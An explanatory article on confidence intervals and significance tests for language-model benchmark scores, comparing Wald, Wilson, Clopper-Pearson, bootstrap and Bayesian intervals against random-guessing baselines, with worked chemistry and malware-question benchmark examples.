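# Confidence intervals and significance tests for benchmark scores against random baselines in language model evaluation

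## What a benchmark score estimates, and what it means to beat random guessing

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cover school mathematics, medical licensing questions, computer programming and many other areas. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and follow progress. Each individually scored question or task is called an item. Many benchmarks also divide their items into named sub-tasks, such as school subjects or question types, and score each one separately.

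The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the system got right. Accuracy describes one run exactly, but most readers want to know how well the system handles questions of that kind, and the benchmark contains only some of them. Part of the score may also come from lucky guesses, especially where the system picks from a short list of options. Significance tests and confidence intervals, which statisticians developed in the 1920s and 1930s, are the standard tools for both problems and apply to benchmark scores with little change.

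### The score as an estimate

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) presents a method for analyzing language model evaluations that assumes a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a very large population of possible questions. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a post from Miller's company, Anthropic, calls this population a "question universe". It says a score depends partly on the "luck of the draw", because a different set of questions could have given a different score.

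Few benchmarks choose their questions at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling, even as part of their method. It gives the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The methods below account for chance variation in which questions are drawn, but they don't correct for bias in how the questions are chosen.

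Let *p* be the share of the whole population of questions that a system would answer correctly. Each item drawn at random is then a trial that the system passes with probability *p*, like the toss of a weighted coin. Items differ in difficulty, of course, and a system may be nearly certain of one and hopeless at the next. This does not upset the model as long as the draws are independent, because before anyone knows which item will come up, the chance of a right answer is *p* every time. (Questions that share a passage or a template do upset it, and need separate treatment.)

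The observed score is the point estimate of *p*, a single number with no statement of its error. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value over repeated draws. For items marked simply right or wrong, with *n* items, it is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Nobody knows *p*, so in practice one puts the observed score in its place.

A system that answers 8 of 20 questions correctly scores 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = 0.110, or 11 percentage points. If the true rate were exactly 40%, about 96% of all 20-question samples would produce between 4 and 12 right answers (scores of 20% to 60%). Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so at the same score it falls to 5.5 points with 80 items. With 5,000 items, the size of the mathematics benchmark MATH, it falls to 0.7 points.

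This matters most for sub-tasks, because *n* in the formula is then the number of items in the sub-task alone. A score of 40% on a 1,000-item benchmark has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the benchmark is split into fifty equal sub-tasks, each has 20 items, and a score of 40% on one of them has a standard error of about 11 points.

All of this treats accuracy on the wider population of questions as the target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this generalized accuracy in its *New Report* of February 2026. Accuracy on the fixed set of questions alone, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, is a different target and requires a different calculation.

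### Eight right out of twenty

Suppose each of the 20 questions has four options, one of which is correct. The random baseline, or chance level, is the expected score of a specified guessing method that ignores the content of the question. Picking one of the four options at random gives an expected score of 25%, or five correct answers out of 20. Other question formats have different baselines, some of which are harder to calculate.

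The system got eight right, three more than a guesser would average. To judge whether three is a lot, we start with the null hypothesis, the claim that a test is meant to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the system does no better than the random baseline, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 25%. Testers calculate with 25% because, of all those rates, it makes a high score most likely.

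The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The exact binomial test finds it by adding up the probabilities of getting at least the observed number of items right by guessing. The probability that a guesser gets exactly *k* of 20 right is

P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) counts the ways of choosing which *k* items are the right ones. For *k* = 8 there are 125,970 ways. Each particular pattern of eight right and twelve wrong has a probability of about 0.000000483, and the product is 0.0609. To get from one value of *k* to the next, multiply by (20 − *k*)/(*k* + 1) and divide by 3, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.25. So P(9) = 0.0609 × 12/9 ÷ 3 = 0.0271, and the rest follow the same way.

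| Right answers out of 20 | Probability of exactly this many by guessing | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1124 | 0.2142 |
| 8 | 0.0609 | 0.1018 |
| 9 | 0.0271 | 0.0409 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0139 |
| 11 | 0.0030 | 0.0039 |
| 12 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |
| 13 or more | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Each entry in the last column is the sum of the probabilities from that row down, apart from rounding. For eight right answers the p-value is 0.102, which means a pure guesser would do at least this well on about one such test in ten. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a score of nine (p-value 0.041) is significant but a score of eight is not. The p-value of 0.102 can be computed in a spreadsheet with 1-BINOM.DIST(7,20,0.25,TRUE), or in Python with scipy.stats.binomtest and its alternative set to "greater".

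One item can decide whether a score is significant on larger tests too. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) tests reasoning about pairs of sentences in two Cameroonian language varieties. Each run has 114 predictions and a baseline of one in three, so random guessing gets 38 right on average. A score of 47 right gives p = 0.047 and a score of 46 gives p = 0.070, so a cutoff of 0.05 would count the first as a success and the second as a failure even though they differ by only one answer.

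The 0.05 cut-off is only a convention. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used the same binomial sum but rejected guessing only when the p-value was at most 0.00001. They asked language models to find the first step of a path through a graph with *k* equal branches, where a guess succeeds one time in *k*. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, a guesser averages ten correct answers. A model needed 26 to pass, whereas the 0.05 cut-off would have required 16. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that the analyst should fix the cut-off in advance as part of the study's design, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

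The same goes for the direction of the test. The one-sided test above counts only high scores as evidence against guessing, while a two-sided test also counts scores far below chance. A common two-sided method adds the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one, which here include zero and one right answer. This raises the p-value for eight right from 0.102 to 0.126 and for nine right from 0.041 to 0.065, so nine right is significant at the 0.05 level only in the one-sided test. Greenland and colleagues reject the rule that analysts should always use two-sided p-values, because a one-sided question calls for a one-sided test. "Does the system beat guessing?" is a one-sided question, but an analyst who chooses the direction after seeing the score makes the result look stronger than it is.

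### What the p-value leaves open

The p-value of 0.102 is calculated on the assumption that the system was guessing, so it is not the probability that the system was guessing. That probability also depends on how common guessers are. Suppose half the systems in a batch guess and the other half have a true rate of 40%. A guesser gets exactly eight right with probability 0.061, and one of the better systems does so with probability 0.180, so about 25% of the systems that score exactly eight are guessers. If 90% of the batch were guessers, that share would be about 75%, although the p-value would still be 0.102.

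A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that the system was guessing. On a 20-question test, a system with a true rate of 40%, 15 points above chance, would get the nine or more right answers needed for significance only about 40% of the time.

A score above 25% does not by itself show that a system beats guessing. On a 20-item test with a 25% baseline, a guesser gets six or more right about 38% of the time. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports that two smaller models, Mathstral and LLaMA, got 21.94% and 31.01% of the multiple-choice questions right, and judges neither score significantly above random guessing. On the same questions, GPT-4o scored 56.71% and Claude 3.5 scored 61.53%, which the paper treats as better than guessing. Without the comparison with chance, a reader might well have ranked LLaMA above Mathstral and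 credited it with some knowledge of data structures.

Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including the null hypothesis. It may be small because the system does better than random guessing, but also because the tester used the wrong baseline or tried several prompts and reported the best.

### From the test to an interval

The same test can be applied to true rates other than 25%. If the true rate is 20%, the probability of eight or more right out of 20 is 0.032, so the test rejects 20% at the 0.05 level. If the true rate is 30%, the probability is 0.228, and the test does not reject it. With eight right out of 20, the test rejects true rates below 21.7% but not those above it, so the range from 21.7% upward is a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate.

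The interval contains the 25% baseline, which agrees with the test's p-value of 0.102 being above 0.05. With nine right answers, the lower limit rises to 25.9%, so the interval excludes the baseline, and the p-value falls below 0.05. Greenland and colleagues describe confidence intervals in general as the set of values whose test gives a p-value above 0.05. The interval is more informative than the single test because it also shows how far above chance the system might be.

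Most published intervals have two ends. Miller's simple version, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 18.5% to 61.5% for eight right out of 20, though other formulas give somewhat different limits for a test this small. A two-ended 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% of the error on each side, so it matches a one-sided test at 0.025, and it can seem to conflict with a one-sided test at 0.05. Nine right out of 20 passes the one-sided test at 0.05, but the two-ended interval that matches the exact test starts at about 23%, below the baseline. Both calculations are correct but use different cut-offs, and a careful author states which one applies.

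A confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 95%. This share is called the coverage, and it is a property of the method. Any one interval, such as 18.5% to 61.5%, either contains the true rate or does not, so saying it has a 95% chance of containing that rate is a common mistake. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand, as in the example of the mixed batch.

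The mistake is very common among people with training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals read these statistics. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. More experienced respondents did no better. Critics have disputed the wording of that questionnaire, but other studies in the review found similar problems. Intervals do seem to help with one relevant error. Among Australian students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a test, compared with 13% when they saw it as an interval.

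### How rarely benchmark authors do this

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and found that 16.0% of them (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They drew the papers from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing (from 2020 for the three language conferences). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

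The 16% figure is approximate. In a check on 50 articles, the automatic screen wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and where two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed on about 68% of answers on average, with no separate figure for the question about statistics. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Errors of this size could hardly turn 16% into a majority. The 16% is also a generous count of papers that compare a score with chance, because it includes any error bar or test. The reviewers recorded scores for subsets of items in 363 cases and none in 91, so most benchmark papers report the small-sample scores that most need an error bar.

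One exception is the 2024 technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which Miller credits with including simple confidence intervals. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, also has a built-in function for the standard error. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, still cites the 16% as the state of the field, and found that two popular commercial tools, Weave and promptfoo, give no measure of uncertainty. Official guidance has started to change. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to measure the sub-components of an ability separately and to check whether a benchmark has enough items, although the guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

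For items marked right or wrong, the binomial test needs only the number of right answers, the number of items and the baseline, so the system does not have to answer any extra questions. Computation is therefore a weak reason to leave the test out. Bean and colleagues allow that confidence intervals may sometimes take too much computation, which may be true for long agent tasks that an evaluator must run many times.

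## A 20-question tool-use test: ways to calculate a confidence interval

LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, has published several small benchmarks of tool use, a model's ability to call functions that a program provides. In one of them, the model has 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet, and must type a given word by calling them in the right order and then stop. The words range from "a" and "cat" to "keyboard" and "communication". LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* describes GPT-4 failing even a simple case, in which it typed "aaaa" correctly but then continued until it had typed it twice.

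LangChain's charts show one standard error on each side of every score. Even under ideal conditions, that range contains the true rate only about 68% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used the usual method to calculate 95% intervals from the public results for the 26-tool task, which has 20 questions. Some intervals extended past 100%, and others had zero width. Both problems also occurred with a 15-question AIME mathematics exam.

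Tests of this size are common because good questions are expensive to write. FrontierMath, a benchmark written with more than 60 mathematicians, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues also argue that a large benchmark made of different sub-tasks still has the problem of small samples, because the analyst has to treat each sub-task separately.

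All the methods below start from the same two numbers, *X* right answers and *n* questions. For comparisons with chance, the example is still the four-option test with a 25% baseline, since nobody could guess their way through the typing task. (Three random letters spell "cat" once in 17,576 tries.)

### The normal approximation

The usual interval rests on the central limit theorem, the "CLT" of Bowyer and colleagues' title. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results varies from sample to sample roughly along a normal curve, whatever the individual results look like. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center, which gives the interval

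score ± 1.96 × √( score × (1 − score) / *n* )

Statisticians call this the Wald interval, and it is the simple version that Miller uses.

The trouble comes from using the observed score in place of the true rate inside the square root. If a system gets all 20 questions right, the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty after only 20 questions. If it gets 19 right, as GPT-4 did on another of LangChain's tasks, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues show that the interval extends beyond the possible range when the score, or 1 minus the score, is below 1/(1 + *n*/1.96²). With 20 questions that threshold is 16.1%, so the interval extends too far for 1, 2, 3, 17, 18 or 19 right answers, and it has no width for 0 or 20. Eight of the 21 possible scores therefore produce an interval that is plainly wrong.

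Cutting the Wald interval off at 100% doesn't fix it, because the lower end is wrong too. For 19 right out of 20, the interval starts at 85.4%, so it excludes a true rate of 80%. But a system with that true rate gets 19 or more right in about 7% of 20-question tests, which is too often to rule out 80%.

### Wilson's interval

In 1927 Edwin Wilson kept the normal curve and changed the standard error. Take any candidate true rate *p*. If *p* were the truth, the standard error would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with no need for the observed score. The Wilson interval contains every *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of these standard errors. At its two ends the distance is exactly 1.96, so

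(score − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

This is a quadratic equation in *p*. For 8 right out of 20 it becomes 23.84*p*² − 19.84*p* + 3.2 = 0, with solutions 21.9% and 61.3%. In general the ends are

(*X* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (*n* + 3.84) × √( *n* × score × (1 − score) + 0.96 )

The first term is the center of the interval, which is nearly the score the system would have had with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. This moves the interval toward 50%, by a lot on a small test and by very little on a large one. If all *n* answers are right, the lower end is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), which is 83.9% for 20 questions, and the upper end is 100%.

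Recent evaluations use Wilson intervals for this reason. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) counted how often certain features appeared in 30 model responses per condition, and many of the counts were 0 or 30. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 30 runs from 0% to 11.4%, whereas the normal approximation (Wald) interval would have had zero width. The two methods also differ for less extreme scores. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a score of 88% on 30 observations has a Wald interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. With about 300 observations, the two intervals differ by only half a point at each end.

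In 1998, Agresti and Coull proposed a shortcut for people with a simple calculator. It adds two right and two wrong answers to the result, then applies the Wald formula. A score of 8 out of 20 becomes 10 out of 24, which gives an interval of 21.9% to 61.4%. The interval can still extend past 100% when the score is very high.

The Wilson interval is an approximation, and it is least accurate when a system's true success rate is close to 0% or 100%. A system with a true rate of 99.2% gets at least one of 20 questions wrong in about 15% of tests. The Wilson interval for 19 correct answers ends at 99.1%, so it excludes the true rate in all of those tests. A 95% interval should do so in only about 5% of tests.

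### The exact interval of Clopper and Pearson

Clopper and Pearson (1934) used binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal curve. The lower end of their interval is the true rate at which a system would get *X* or more right with probability 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get *X* or fewer right with the same probability. This is the two-sided version of the one-sided interval from the exact binomial test. For 8 right out of 20, the interval is 19.1% to 63.9%.

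When every answer is right, you can calculate the lower end of the interval without software. The probability of 20 right out of 20 is *p*²⁰, and setting this to 0.025 gives *p* = 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%. For other scores, the ends are quantiles of the beta distribution, a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1. For 8 right out of 20, the spreadsheet formulas are BETA.INV(0.025,8,13) for the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975,9,12) for the upper end.

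The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Because the number of right answers is a whole number, the chance of error on each side can rarely be exactly 2.5%, so the method keeps it at or below that. Coverage is therefore usually above 95%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be for 95% coverage on average.

### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap calculates the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The simplest version, described in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), draws a new sample of the same size from the system's scored answers, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the accuracy of that sample, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

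When items are marked right or wrong, we can calculate the bootstrap interval without drawing any resamples. With 8 right out of 20, each redrawn answer has a 40% chance of being right, so the number right in a resample follows the binomial distribution for 20 questions and a 40% rate. Its 2.5th percentile is 4 and its 97.5th is 12, so the interval runs from 20% to 60%. Resampling adds no information in this case, and the ends of the interval can only be multiples of 5%.

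The bootstrap also shares the worst fault of the normal approximation. If all 20 answers are right, every resample contains 20 right answers, and the interval has zero width. More elaborate versions correct for bias and skew, but they can't do much when all 1,000 resamples are identical. The bootstrap is useful because it works for any metric, including ones with no standard interval formula. *Spark-LLM-Eval* offers it for such cases and uses Wilson's formula for accuracy. For the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals still contained the true value too rarely.

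### The Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which states how plausible each true rate was before the test. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *X* right and *n* − *X* wrong answers, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *X* and 1 + *n* − *X*. The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% points is a 95% credible interval. For 8 right out of 20, the distribution is Beta(9, 13) and the interval is 21.8% to 61.6%.

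Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this one has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. The result therefore depends on which prior is used. After 8 right out of 20, the uniform prior leaves a 5.6% probability that the true rate is 25% or lower, compared with about 25% for the earlier batch in which half the systems were guessers. The uniform prior gives 25% no more weight than any other rate, although it is one of the more likely rates for a weak system on a four-option test. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because an informative one is hard to justify and can introduce bias.

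For 20 right out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. It always excludes the 100% accuracy of a system that never makes a mistake, because the method cuts 2.5% off each end of the distribution. Taking the most probable 95% of the distribution instead gives 86.7% to 100%.

### Side by side

| Method | 8 of 20 right | 9 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 18.5% to 61.5% | 23.2% to 66.8% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
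| Wilson | 21.9% to 61.3% | 25.8% to 65.8% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 19.1% to 63.9% | 23.1% to 68.5% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 20% to 60% | 25% to 65% | 85% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21.8% to 61.6% | 25.7% to 66.0% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Three of the rows take one line each in Python:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta
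binomtest(8, 20).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
binomtest(8, 20).proportion_ci(method="exact")   # Clopper-Pearson
beta(9, 13).interval(0.95)                       # Bayesian, uniform prior
```

With eight right, every interval contains the 25% baseline, so none of the methods supports the claim that the system beats guessing. Every interval also extends to at least 60%, so the result is also compatible with a system that answers most questions correctly. The choice of method hardly matters on a large test. For 400 right out of 1,000, the Wald interval is 37.0% to 43.0% and the Wilson interval is 37.0% to 43.1%.

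### How often each interval contains the true rate

An analyst can check coverage only when the true accuracy is known, which in practice means simulating data. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests with independent answers at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total. They computed intervals for every test at stated confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for each bootstrap, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

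The normal approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than their stated confidence level. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at all four test sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true accuracy more often than stated.

Zero-width intervals account for much of the shortfall. If all true accuracies are equally likely, so are all scores from 0 to *n*. With three questions, two of the four possible scores (0 and 3) give normal and bootstrap intervals that have no width and cannot contain the true accuracy. Their coverage therefore cannot exceed 50%, whatever confidence level the analyst chooses. The maximum is 82% with 10 questions, 94% with 30 and 98% with 100.

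The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because the true accuracies follow the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage equals the stated level. To test the effect of a mismatch, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from narrower ranges, centered near 17%, 50% and 83%, while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the excess shrank fairly quickly as questions were added. The Wilson interval has no prior, so its good result does not depend on this match.

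Arawjo reached a similar conclusion with a different design. He simulated scores at twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, and also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark's score as the truth. The Wilson interval and the similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval did best on a measure that combines width and coverage. He recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong scores and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would report none for a ten-question sub-task.

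These simulations all assume independent questions, and related questions can make the true uncertainty much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) computed Wilson intervals, then resampled whole groups of related trials, which typically gave intervals about four times as wide.

### Is the exact interval too cautious?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, which is wider than it needs to be. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, found that it is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/*n* on average, whatever the true rate. That is a noticeable 5 percentage points with 20 questions, but only 1 point with 100. The difference matters little on a large benchmark. For a system that scores around 50%, an interval 5 points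 wide takes roughly 1,577 questions with Clopper-Pearson and 1,537 with the Jeffreys interval.

Thulin also found a simple link between the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 8 right out of 20, the lower exact limit equals the lower Bayesian limit for 7 right out of 19, and the upper exact limit equals the upper Bayesian limit for 8 right out of 19. In effect, the exact method drops one right answer when it sets the lower limit and one wrong answer when it sets the upper limit, so its interval always extends further in both directions than the Bayesian one.

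The two camps disagree about what "95%" means. Clopper and Pearson treat it as the minimum coverage for every true rate. Many modern statisticians treat it as an average over the possible rates, and by that standard the Wilson interval is right and the Clopper-Pearson interval is too wide. But an interval that averages 95% can have lower coverage at some rates. Thulin calculated that with 250 observations and true rates between 1% and 99%, coverage drops as low as about 93% for the Wilson interval and about 88% for the Jeffreys interval. These low points are mostly near 0% and 100%, so they matter little for a system that gets half its questions right.

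The choice of method matters more when the claim is about a success rate near 0% or 100%, such as "this model almost never succeeds at the dangerous task". If a model fails all 20 attempts, the exact interval for its true success rate extends up to 16.8%, and Wilson's extends to 16.1%. The gap is small, and some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated confidence level.

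Thulin's argument for exact intervals also assumes that the binomial model is true, which he thinks is often the case for yes-or-no data. Few benchmarks sample their questions at random, so the coverage guarantee is less useful for them, and the narrower Wilson interval seems the better default for reporting an ordinary score.

### Which interval goes with which test

The Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals each come from a different test. The Clopper-Pearson interval matches the exact binomial test with 2.5% on each side. The Wilson interval matches a normal test that uses the standard error at the baseline, and the Wald interval matches one that uses the standard error at the observed score. Near the significance threshold, these tests can give different results for the same data.

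The methods disagree when a model answers 9 of 20 questions correctly (45%) and the random baseline is 25%. To compare the score with the baseline, the Wilson method computes the standard error at 25%, which gives √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20) = 0.097. The score is 2.07 standard errors above the baseline, more than 1.96, so the Wilson interval (from 25.8%) excludes chance. The Wald method computes the standard error at 45%, which gives 0.111. The score is then only 1.80 standard errors above the baseline, so the Wald interval (from 23.2%) includes chance. The Clopper-Pearson interval (from 23.1%) also includes it, because the one-sided p-value of 0.041 is above 0.025. The Bayesian interval excludes it, and the bootstrap interval begins at exactly 25%.

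So an author who calculates all five intervals for this score can pick whichever conclusion they prefer. The table below shows the results for a pure guesser who takes the 20-question test many times. It leaves out the bootstrap because one end of its interval falls exactly on 25% for scores of two and nine.

| Method | Interval lies wholly below 25% | Interval lies wholly above 25% | Interval contains 25% |
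|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 9.1% | 1.4% | 89.5% |
| Wilson | 2.4% | 4.1% | 93.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.4% | 1.4% | 96.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.4% | 4.1% | 93.5% |

The column for intervals wholly above 25% is the relevant one for whether a system beats chance, because it shows how often a guesser is wrongly judged to have skill. This happens in 4.1% of tests with Wilson's interval, although the rate for a two-sided 95% interval should be 2.5%. It rarely happens with the Wald interval, but only because most of that interval's errors are in the other direction, wrongly placing a guesser below chance in 9.1% of tests.

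Wilson's interval describes the score well, but the exact binomial test and its matching one-sided exact limit are safer for claiming that a system beats chance. Thulin notes that one-sided Wald and Wilson intervals perform very poorly, so the exact limit is a better choice than a one-sided Wilson limit. The one-sided form of binomtest gives both the limit and the p-value.

A p-value and a confidence interval can disagree even when they come from the same software. By default, binomtest gives the common two-sided p-value, which need not split the error evenly, but its exact interval puts 2.5% on each side. The p-value can therefore fall below 0.05 while the interval still contains the baseline. Arawjo met the same problem when choosing a default test for comparing two systems on right-or-wrong items. He chose McNemar's mid-p test over the Wilcoxon test, which was slightly more powerful but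 disagreed with the accompanying interval about three times as often.

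## Chemistry and malware questions: working out the random baseline for each sub-task

On a test where every question has four options and one right answer, the random baseline is 25%. Many benchmarks have no such simple baseline because they ask for a number or a written answer, accept several options at once, or mix questions with different numbers of options. Two benchmarks from 2025, one for chemistry and one for cybersecurity, include their own baseline calculations.

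### Counting atoms

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions about organic molecules. Each molecule appears as a SMILES string, a line of text that encodes its structure ("CCO" is ethanol). The model has to write its own answer rather than choose from a list of options.

For sub-tasks with whole-number answers, the random baseline depends on how Runcie and colleagues picked the molecules. For carbon counting, they took two molecules for each number of carbon atoms from 3 to 27, which gives 50 questions with 25 possible answers. A guesser who knows the range and picks a number from it at random is right one time in 25 on average. For ring counting, they took eight molecules for each number of rings from one to six. For the shortest-path task, which is to count the bonds separating two marked atoms,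 they took three molecules for each distance from 3 to 20. The last two columns below come from the exact binomial test.

| Sub-task | Questions | Baseline | Right by guessing, on average | Fewest right for p below 0.05 | p-value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon counting | 50 | 1/25 (4.0%) | 2 | 5 (10%) | 0.049 |
| Ring counting | 48 | 1/6 (16.7%) | 8 | 13 (27%) | 0.047 |
| Shortest path (one notation) | 54 | 1/18 (5.6%) | 3 | 7 (13%) | 0.029 |

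GPT-4o scored 4% on carbon counting (two out of 50), which equals the average for random guessing. On the shortest-path task it scored 11% (six out of 54), double the random baseline, but the p-value is 0.078. A score of 11% on ring counting would have been below chance.

These baselines assume a particular guesser. Picking a number from 1 to 50 at random would get only 2% of the carbon questions right on average. Always answering "20" would score exactly 4%, because the set holds exactly two molecules for each carbon count. A longer string usually means more carbons, so a system that could estimate the count to within two from the string's length, and then picked at random among those five numbers, would score about 20%. It would rightly beat the random baseline, because it used the question, but its score wouldn't show that it can count carbons.

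In the atom-mapping task, the model sees the same molecule written as two different strings and must match each atom in one to the corresponding atom in the other. With *N* atoms there are *N*! possible matchings (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1), so the random baseline is 1/*N*!. For ten atoms, that is one in 3,628,800. A guesser who matched only atoms of the same element would do better. If the molecule had eight carbons, a nitrogen and an oxygen, that guesser would succeed one time in 8!, or 40,320. Under either baseline, a single right answer is strong evidence against guessing. GPT-4o got none right, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, got 52% right at its highest setting.

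Runcie and colleagues put the baseline at or close to zero for the other four categories, in which the model must name a molecule, predict the product of a reaction, work out a structure from laboratory spectra or calculate a property from data on similar molecules. The shortest-path molecules appear in two notations, which makes 108 questions, so a guesser averages 2 + 8 + 6 = 16 right answers, or 2.0% of the whole benchmark. The three non-reasoning models they tested scored 3% to 7% overall, which is close to that baseline, but GPT-4o predicted 18% of the reaction products correctly, and a guesser would get none of those. Its overall score combined a real ability in one sub-task with chance-level results in others.

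### Malware questions with several right answers

CyberSOCEval, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests skills that security analysts use. For its malware questions, CrowdStrike ran malicious programs in an isolated environment and recorded what they did. The model reads the record and answers 609 multiple-choice questions, many with more than one correct option. An answer counts only if the model selects all the correct options and no others. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reports model scores of about 23% to 34%. Its random baseline is 0.63% to 4.3%, depending on the guessing method.

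The lower figure assumes nine options per question and a guesser who first decides how many options to tick, with each number from one to nine equally likely, and then ticks a random set of that size. For a question with *K* correct options, the guesser picks the right number one time in nine and then the right set one time in C(9, *K*), the number of ways to choose *K* options from nine. Each row below multiplies the chance of getting both right by the share of questions with *K* correct options.

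| Correct options (*K*) | Share of questions | Possible sets of this size | Chance of an exact match | Contribution to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.82% | 9 | 1/81 | 0.479% |
| 2 | 23.19% | 36 | 1/324 | 0.072% |
| 3 | 17.27% | 84 | 1/756 | 0.023% |
| 4 | 11.68% | 126 | 1/1,134 | 0.010% |
| 5 | 4.11% | 126 | 1/1,134 | 0.004% |
| 6 | 2.63% | 84 | 1/756 | 0.003% |
| 7 | 1.15% | 36 | 1/324 | 0.004% |
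| 8 | 0.99% | 9 | 1/81 | 0.012% |
| 9 | 0.16% | 1 | 1/9 | 0.018% |

The last column adds up to 0.625%, which Deason and colleagues round to 0.63%. The higher figure, 4.3%, assumes a guesser who always ticks one option. This guesser can be right only on the 236 questions, out of 608 in the calculation, that have a single correct option, and has a one in nine chance on each of them, which gives 236/608 × 1/9 = 4.3%.

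Tossing a coin for each of the nine options would give a score outside this range, because it would match the answer only one time in 2⁹ = 512, or 0.2%. The assumption of nine options also looks doubtful, because the question-writing code in the same paper accepts only questions with eight options or fewer. If every question had six options, always ticking one option would score 6.5%.

None of this affects the verdict on models that score 23% or more, or on more recent results. In *CT0* (2026), a basic Qwen model got 97 of 478 malware questions exactly right (20.3%), while a guesser who always ticks one option would average about 21 questions right.

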